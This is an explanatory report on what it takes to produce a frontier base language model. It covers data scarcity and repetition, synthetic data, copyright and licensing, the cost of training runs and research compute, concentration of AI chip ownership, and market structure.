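The constant $R^{*}$, fitted to the results, is about 15. This makes four epochs worth 3.7 times the unique text, almost as good as new data. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.5 times the unique text, and the value never exceeds 16 times, however often the text is repeated. This fits one of the larger comparisons well, in which a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens.

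The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it implies that further passes never do harm. In practice, a model eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left most such runs out of the fit. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, kept them in. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check did worse than a single pass over the same text.

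Chai and Xiong measured the value of repetition directly, by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, follows

$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

where $D$ counts all training tokens including repeats. That is about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300, so today's habit of training small models on huge amounts of text also makes repetition more useful. With a fixed collection, though, larger models tolerate less of it. The best number of epochs on the same text fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. These are tiny models by current standards, and nobody has published a comparable test at the frontier.

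Kim and colleagues asked how much a developer could get from a small dataset with unlimited computation. Working with 200 million tokens, they made two main changes. They raised weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result this approach could reach. Distilling a group of eight models into one kept 83% of the benefit. Their extrapolation suggests that the advantage would persist at larger scales, but reaching V4-Pro's scale would mean extrapolating to 165,000 times the size of their main dataset.

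### Synthetic text and other kinds of data

Models can also write training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day in 2024. At that rate, they would produce 36.5 trillion words in a year, more than V4-Pro's entire training text.

Synthetic text is therefore easy to produce in quantity, but training on it risks model collapse. When each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones, rare words and unusual ideas drop out, and the text becomes more uniform and less like human writing. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, because the developer can discard the mistakes. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, entirely on synthetic examples. It is much less clear how a developer should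 check a synthetic essay or work of history.

Developers now treat machine text found on the web differently from text they generate for training. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data to lower the risk of model collapse. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) lists synthetic question-and-answer pairs among the main components of the company's training data. Developers can inspect text they generated for a purpose, but they have little idea where the anonymous machine text on the web came from.

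Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens, and its video to about 1,350 trillion. At the recent growth rate, using them would postpone the data shortage by a couple of years at most, even if a language model learned as much from a token of video as from a token of text. There is better evidence that code helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of training data, even for tests that involve only ordinary language.

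All of these methods except adding code use more computation to make up for a shortage of text. Repetition means more training on each document, Kim's approach means training many models instead of one, and synthetic text requires a model to write it. A shortage of text therefore does the least harm to the companies that already have the most chips.

### Who can get text that others can't

A great deal of writing never reaches the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, several times the effective public stock. Only the owners of Facebook, WhatsApp and similar services could train on this text. Their advantage is limited because much of it is low quality, training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, and no single company holds all of it. Even training on all of it would delay the shortage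 of text by only an estimated year and a half.

In China, closed platforms matter more. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and English nearly half, and that WeChat and Douyin don't share their data with outside developers. In June 2026, the Chinese government announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

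Developers can also pay for access to some text. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. That May, the Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, at more than $250 million over five years. Smaller developers sign such agreements too. DeepSeek (2026) says it trained V4 on public web data and on datasets licensed from third parties. It doesn't identify them, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that the technical report names no datasets or licence sources either.

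Websites are increasingly restricting the collection of their text. Most sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers (automated visitors) may collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced how these files and sites' terms of service changed across 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets, including C4, a widely used selection from Common Crawl. Between 2023 and 2024, sites fully restricted more than 5% of all the text in C4, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, announced that it would block AI crawlers by default for new customers. Stan reports that Chinese publishers are also adding bans on AI training.

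Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so the restrictions most disadvantage developers who respect them. They also favour companies that collected their text early, since a site that blocks crawlers today can't take back a copy made in 2022. Newcomers can use Common Crawl's public archive to reduce this advantage, but only for older pages.

### Copyright as a cost of data

US law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use, but the courts have not settled how far it covers AI training. In June 2025, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use and that the company could lawfully buy printed books and scan them, but that it had no right to build a library from pirated copies. Another federal judge in California ruled for Meta that month on the evidence before him, but wrote that copying protected works to train AI without permission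 will often be illegal.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, in a settlement that received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. At the same price, text equal to V4-Pro's 264 million books would cost almost $800 billion. The settlement paid for piracy, so it doesn't indicate what a licence would cost, but no developer could license a whole pre-training dataset at close to that price.

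On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for the AI developer ROSS Intelligence to train a search tool on summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a competing legal database. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted text is fair use. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026) describes the case that could do most to answer that question, the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which were still pending in November.

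Buying books seems to be the safest way to get them for now. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report from July 2026 on AI companies buying up used books, describes single orders of between 1,000 and a million copies and a fivefold rise in booksellers' sales within months. A start-up can place an order at the low end of that range, whereas a copyright claim as large as the one Anthropic faced would probably put it out of business.

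### Whether text or computation is the harder barrier

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data is "the true limiting factor" in the long run, because web data grows roughly in a straight line while the computation available for training grows exponentially, and a developer can always add chips or train for longer. This fairly describes the problem facing the richest companies. A new entrant has nearly the opposite problem, because it can download text for free but has to pay for every chip.

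Free datasets can now supply most of the text for pre-training a large language model. Motif Technologies trained Motif 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 13.2 billion active parameters, on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and about 70% of them came from datasets that the chipmaker Nvidia has published. Motif's tokens are longer than usual, so other developers would count the same text as more than 15 trillion tokens. In the company's own tests, the model is competitive with leading open-weight models.

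Motif Technologies used about $10^{24}$ FLOP for the training, by the 6ND rule. It had about a fifth of the text and a thousandth of the computation of a frontier run of $10^{27}$ FLOP at the optimal ratio. Both frontier figures are estimates, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the gap in text to be larger than the gap in computation. Computation is clearly the harder barrier for a general-purpose model that works mainly in English.

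For other languages and specialised fields, text can be harder to get than chips. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one large web collection for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian leaves about 100 million tokens. By their formula, repeating that text endlessly would make it worth at most 1.6 billion fresh tokens, about a twenty-thousandth of V4-Pro's training text. More chips wouldn't help a developer in that position, who has to find more text or rely on what a model learns from other languages.

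An entrant that uses free datasets also remains partly dependent on other developers, even if it trains its own model to avoid that. Motif Technologies filtered some of Nvidia's data further and chose how to mix it with its own, but Nvidia had chosen the contents of the collections that supplied most of the text.

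## What it costs to produce a base model

A new developer pays for computation by the chip-hour, so the price of a training run follows from its FLOP count. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, make the conversion like this:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

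Dividing the training computation $C$ by the speed a chip actually reaches gives chip-seconds, and the 3,600 turns those into hours. Take a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. An H100 has a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation, the run needs

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{(9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.35 \times 3600} \approx 4.0 \times 10^{8}\ \text{chip-hours}$$

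At $2 an hour, those 400 million chip-hours cost $0.8 billion. With 200,000 chips, the run would last 84 days.

All of the inputs are uncertain. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Their utilisation range is for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. Meta achieved up to 43% utilisation on H100s.

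| Assumption changed | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 401 million | $0.80 billion |
| Utilisation of 43% | 327 million | $0.65 billion |
| Utilisation of 15% | 936 million | $1.87 billion |
| Price of $1.50 an hour | 401 million | $0.60 billion |
| Price of $3.00 an hour | 401 million | $1.20 billion |
| 8-bit arithmetic, with a peak of $1.513 \times 10^{15}$ | 262 million | $0.52 billion |
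| Twice the computation | 802 million | $1.60 billion |
| Utilisation of 15% and price of $3.00 | 936 million | $2.81 billion |

Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10%, each operation costs three and a half times as much as at 35%, so the formula underestimates the cost of any model whose compute total includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

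The next table applies the original assumptions to other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Our World in Data, GPT-6 Astra has overtaken Grok 4 as the model with the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database. The prices are for repeating the computation on H100s at $2 an hour, not what the developers paid.

| Model | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
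|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.25 million | $0.5 million |
| Motif 3 | about $10^{24}$ | 0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base model only | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 7.8 million | $16 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 30 million | $61 million |
| Grok 4 | about $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 401 million | $0.8 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ | 754 million | $1.5 billion |

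At these prices, thousands of companies could afford to repeat GPT-3's training, and a fair number could afford V4-Pro's. But these prices apply only if the developer already knows exactly what to run and gets it right the first time.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

That assumption was central to a public argument about DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of V4. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 gave the training cost as 2.788 million H800 hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The following month, many commentators compared that sum with the billions that American companies were spending, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Sceptics replied that nobody could build such a model for $5.6 million.

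DeepSeek's reported computing time for V3 is consistent with an estimate based on the model's size and training data. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, that takes 2.64 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.66 million for pre-training. The rest of the total was 119,000 chip-hours to extend the length of text the model could handle and 5,000 for post-training.

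DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and small-scale experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Because the figure counts only chip-hours for one run, it also leaves out salaries, the cost of collecting and filtering text, and the time that chips sit idle between runs. V3's post-training used material generated by R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and the 5,000 hours don't include the computation that went into R1. An hourly price also doesn't show the upfront cost of a cluster of 2,048 chips, which someone had to buy before DeepSeek could use it for two months.

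So $5.6 million is a believable price for V3's final training run, but it was a mistake to compare it with whole research budgets. It should be compared with the cost of other final runs, such as the $61 million for Llama 3.1 405B in the table. V3 still cost about a tenth as much, mainly because it uses so few of its parameters for each token.

### Three ways to cost a model

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough public cost estimates, using three methods. The first covers 41 models released by the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

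This method counts the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. Chips lose value because newer ones do more work for the same money. Cottier and colleagues put that decline at $r = 0.14$ orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%, and use this approximation:

$$\text{hardware cost} \approx \text{value per chip at the start} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8760} \times r \ln 10$$

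If a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, each hour of training uses up about $1.47 of that value, since $r \ln 10$ is about 0.32. On average, the chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. GPT-4 was the most expensive model at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million.

The second method multiplies chip-hours by the rental price on a public cloud. Its estimates are about twice as high on average, and Cottier and colleagues regard them as too high for large developers, which own their chips or negotiate private rates. The two methods give similar growth rates for the cost of frontier runs from 2016, at 2.4-fold a year by the first (90% range 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5-fold by the second (2.1 to 3.1). The computation used in these runs grew faster than their cost because chips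 improved.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the cluster used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million, 20 times the cost of the training run. A developer can reuse the cluster, but someone has to finance all of it at the start.

The third method covers a model's whole development, including experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

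| Share of development cost | Counting staff equity | Leaving out equity |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | about 20–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The staff shares are rough estimates. For most of the models, Cottier and colleagues counted the people credited on the paper and assumed that each had typically spent about a fifth of their working time on the project. Gemini Ultra's paper credits 941 people, which helps explain why the model has the highest share. Even so, staff clearly cost far more than electricity, and a newcomer has to compete with the richest companies in the field to hire them.

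None of the three methods includes the cost of buying training data. That omission matters more now than it did in 2024, because Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was as large as the estimated cost of GPT-6 Astra's training run.

### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4 and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. With only weeks to go, the forecast looks good. It measured cost by the value the hardware loses, which comes to about half the rental price. GPT-6 Astra's run comes to $1.5 billion at a rental price of $2 an hour, so the comparable figure is about $0.75 billion. The trend line from GPT-4 gives $0.86 billion for September 2026.

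The match is this close partly by luck. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used for GPT-6 Astra, and it probably didn't train on H100s, which are no longer the newest chips. Epoch AI's database has no computation estimate for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, so a more expensive run may well exist.

Cottier and colleagues cite a bolder prediction that proved less accurate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of all its released models combined.

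### The research behind the final run

That $500 million was about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, which Epoch AI puts at $5 billion. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. This estimate covers one company in one year, but Denain and Wu could test whether the pattern held at two more when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts.

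Denain and Wu took research computing costs from the listing documents. They compared each year's spending with the models the company released in the year starting one quarter later, since developers pay for computation some months before a release. They estimated the cost of the final runs by applying the cost formula to published model details. To allow for uncertain inputs, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and price.

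| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the total still includes research spending on video. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its figure for research computing covers only services bought from other companies, not hardware it owns. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Final runs make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

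Even allowing for large errors, the final run accounts for a minority of the cost at all three companies. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run alone. The newer shares imply that total spending is 4 to 10 times the spending on the final run. Some of the difference is research for later models, but the older assumption now looks too low, and so do the estimates of a model's total cost that relied on it.

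A developer therefore has to pay for a research programme as well as the final training run. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, it would have spent $25 million to $58 million on research computing in addition to the $5.6 million run for V3. A developer with a $1.5 billion final run would spend another $7 billion to $16 billion on research computing. These are loose extrapolations from three companies, but the second helps to explain why so few organisations attempt a frontier model even though dozens of corporations could pay for a single run.

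A follower may be able to skip part of the programme. Denain and Wu note that it can learn from the leaders by reading their papers, picking up rumours, studying how their models behave or training on their outputs. Just knowing that something works saves a lot of searching. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used to develop each one. Among those that took significant resources, the computation required doubled each year. A follower therefore saves increasing amounts of computation by not repeating this research, provided that it can still find out the results.

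If followers do save on experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. MiniMax's 22.6% share seems to fit, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But excluding the video models removes most of MiniMax's lead over the others, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

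The absolute sums are better evidence that following is cheaper than leading. MiniMax spent about 3% as much on research computing as OpenAI had in 2024, and Z.ai spent about 4%. Both companies released models that people use, though neither led the field. A reasonable guess is that a serious follower in 2025 had to spend between $100 million and $300 million a year on computing, plus staff.

### What the leading developers spend now

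Anthropic's application to list its shares, published on October 26, 2026, contains some of the best public figures for a frontier developer. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). These costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, or 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Staff cost another $1.7 billion, including $1.1 billion in stock-based pay.

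Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that this spending has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI started from a higher level and has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

These totals include the cost of computing to serve customers, so they are much larger than the cost of making models. Epoch AI separated the two costs at three companies for 2025, using press reports for Anthropic and listing documents for the other two.

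| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The MiniMax figure is almost identical to the one Denain and Wu give for a full year, so one of the two periods is probably wrong. The Anthropic figures come from projections reported in December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

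It is unclear how much Anthropic spent on research and training in its latest quarter. Applying the 60% would give about $6 billion, but that share may no longer apply because customers' use has grown enormously since 2025. Serving customers took up 60% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. At that rate, it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the entire computing bill. Serving must therefore have become cheaper relative to revenue, but we don't know by how much.

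The price of computing also depends on the length of the contract. Anthropic got about half of its third-quarter computing, $5.0 billion worth, under short-term commitments that it says cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones. A newcomer without the credit to sign a long contract would presumably pay the higher price for all its computing. In October, Anthropic disclosed commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future computing and infrastructure, some lasting as long as 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

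Customers now pay for much of this cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion was nearly twice its computing bill, and its operating loss was $693 million. (Its net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from revaluing financial instruments.) A new developer has no such income, so investors or a government must pay for its research programme until it has a model to sell.

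## Who has the computing power

A new developer that has raised the money still has to get access to chips. A handful of companies own most of them, and several of the best-known model makers own almost none and use chips that belong to others.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave probably own much of the rest, but the records are incomplete.

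Use is harder to estimate. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts that figure into a number of chips. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to judge how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI lab and how much to cloud customers or to ranking posts and advertisements, so its ranges for those two labs are wide.

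| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Days to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 20 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 26 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 32 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 51 |

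The last column divides the 754 million H100-hours estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra by each developer's median, assuming the developer stops all its other work. No developer could do so for long. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve customers and much of the rest for experiments. Still, about 350,000 H100-equivalents could finish the run in 90 days, and all five developers had more than that a year ago.

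They have far more now. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, with the computing power of about 2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's entire capacity nine months earlier.

### Developers that rent

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. OpenAI's has come mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI, xAI was, until SpaceX bought it, the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of its computing power. The AI Now Institute's point that model makers themselves depend on other companies therefore still holds for two of the most important ones.

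They have since spread the risk across more suppliers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave, then agreed to rent data centre capacity from SpaceX, whose own models compete with Anthropic's. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025.

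Google supplies Anthropic with computing, has invested in it and competes with it, so it has a reason to keep the best terms for its own models. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a joint statement from July 2024 in which competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union raised this kind of concern. But the leverage is over price and capacity. Renting chips to Anthropic doesn't give Amazon a say in which text Anthropic trains on, so this dependence differs from the kind that worries people who build on base models.

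### Counting the developers

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Z.ai made two each, and ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each. Seven of the 12 developers are American, three are Chinese, and none is a university.

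At least a dozen organisations had managed a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP by mid-2025. That count is a poor guide to who can compete today, because a run of that size is about a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's and would cost only about $16 million at the rental price used earlier. Inflection, one of the 12, has also largely dropped out, since Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024 as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

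The list also misses developers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes close to the best models, but its pre-training alone, at $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would fall 3% short of the threshold. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. Its data also leaves out models that developers never announce (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). The number of models overstates the number of base models, because entries such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 were probably built on an earlier base model.

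The choice of threshold affects the count more than any of these errors. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's computation. But in the median year, only three notable models used more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run. Measuring quality instead, Korinek and Vipra found that by November 2024, 16 developers had a model that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers.

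### Universities

Academics noticed the shortage before most people had heard of language models. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called it the "compute divide". They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated 2012 as a natural experiment. That year, a system trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won ImageNet, an image recognition contest. Deep learning soon took over AI research but had little effect on fields such as mobile computing. Ahmed and Wahed used conferences in those other fields to estimate how many AI papers each group would have published without the change.

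Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301–500 published five fewer. This is good evidence that deep learning favoured rich institutions, but weaker evidence that chips were the reason, because the same firms were also hiring professors and had private datasets. Ahmed and Wahed inferred the role of computing from the terms in each group's papers.

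The shift is starker among the models themselves. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among the quarter that used the most computation for their time, the share made by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone made 16 of the 23 new models with over a billion parameters, and universities working alone made one.

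Money is only part of the explanation. A large cluster needs engineers to keep it running, while one doctoral student or a small team does much academic work. Some academics also have little interest in improving a method that companies have already explored thoroughly. Many now study models that companies release. By 2021, 65 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, studied or experimented with Google's BERT and related models. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that this leaves companies' unreleased models with less outside scrutiny.

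*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) examined what academics can still pre-train. It surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, who typically had between one and eight graphics chips for a few days at a time. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey recruited through word of mouth and social media, so its percentages are rough. The paper also timed short stretches of training on various chips and extrapolated to full training runs. It estimated that Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters that originally took three days to train on 64 chips, would take 18 days on four A100s, Nvidia's previous generation of chips. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 77 days on eight A100s.

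That is better than many academics assumed, but a current base model takes far more computing power. Even at their full rated speed, four A100s would perform about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations in 18 days, one five-thousandth of the number used to pre-train V4-Pro. An academic can test how a choice of training text affects a small model but can't check whether the result holds for a large one.

Public computing could change this. One respondent in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues mentioned a plan to give Swiss universities 10,000 H100s to share. At 35% utilisation, the universities could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about a month if they used all the chips for nothing else.

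### Countries

Most governments are in much the same position as the universities. Of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

A country doesn't necessarily control the data centres on its territory, however. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three levels: whether the chips are on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. A data centre in Brazil that belongs to Amazon and runs on Nvidia chips is Brazilian only at the first level. Brazil could tax or inspect it, but Amazon decides who can use it, and the American government can restrict which chips go into the next one.

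Most countries cannot reach even the first level. Deloitte quotes Oxford Internet Institute research that found only 34 countries host any public AI computing and only 24 have the kind suitable for training. American and Chinese companies manage 90% of the capacity. Deloitte expects other countries to commit more than $100 billion to their own AI computing in 2026 and to double their 10% share by 2030. Much of that money will probably go to American firms that sell "sovereign" AI. Stanford HAI surveyed such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that these offers increase local control but often shift a country's dependence rather than remove it.

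China is the only country besides the United States that has a large domestic AI industry, its own cloud companies and its own chips. But Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure excludes capacity they rent abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate for the smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would bring China's total to nearly 2 million, which is not much more than OpenAI alone used, and many competing companies share it.

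Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. A larger Chinese site, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

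If Huawei's chips reached 35% utilisation in training, repeating V4-Pro's pre-training at Horinger would take four days, and repeating GPT-6 Astra's would take more than a year. China's shortage of computing power therefore doesn't prevent it from making a very good base model, but it limits the size of the largest runs, the number of experiments and the number of customers a company can serve. DeepSeek seems to be short of computing power for serving customers. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, equal to roughly 80,000 H100s, and TechNode (2026) reports that it wants them for running its models and has no current plans to train on them.

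Chinese-made chips won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

### Why the field might stay small

Economists have a standard explanation for industries like this. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, start from the fact that a developer pays for a model once and can then sell it any number of times. If $F$ is the fixed cost of making the model, $c$ the cost of serving one more unit and $Q$ the number of units sold, then

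$$\text{average cost} = \frac{F}{Q} + c$$

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and $2 to run for every million tokens. A company that sells 1,000 trillion tokens has an average cost of $4 per million. A rival with an identical model and a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $22. The bigger company can profitably charge $5, a price at which the rival can't recover its investment. The rival's disadvantage is greater if the model is general-purpose, because the leader can spread the same development cost over coding, customer service and other uses. Based on production cost alone, a single supplier would be cheapest, which is what economists mean by a natural monopoly.

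Early entrants have a further advantage because they have already secured scarce chips and data. Skilled researchers are also scarce and prefer to work where the most chips are, so a newcomer has to pay extra to attract them. Leading developers have also stopped publishing their methods. Vipra and Korinek expected these conditions to produce very few suppliers at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

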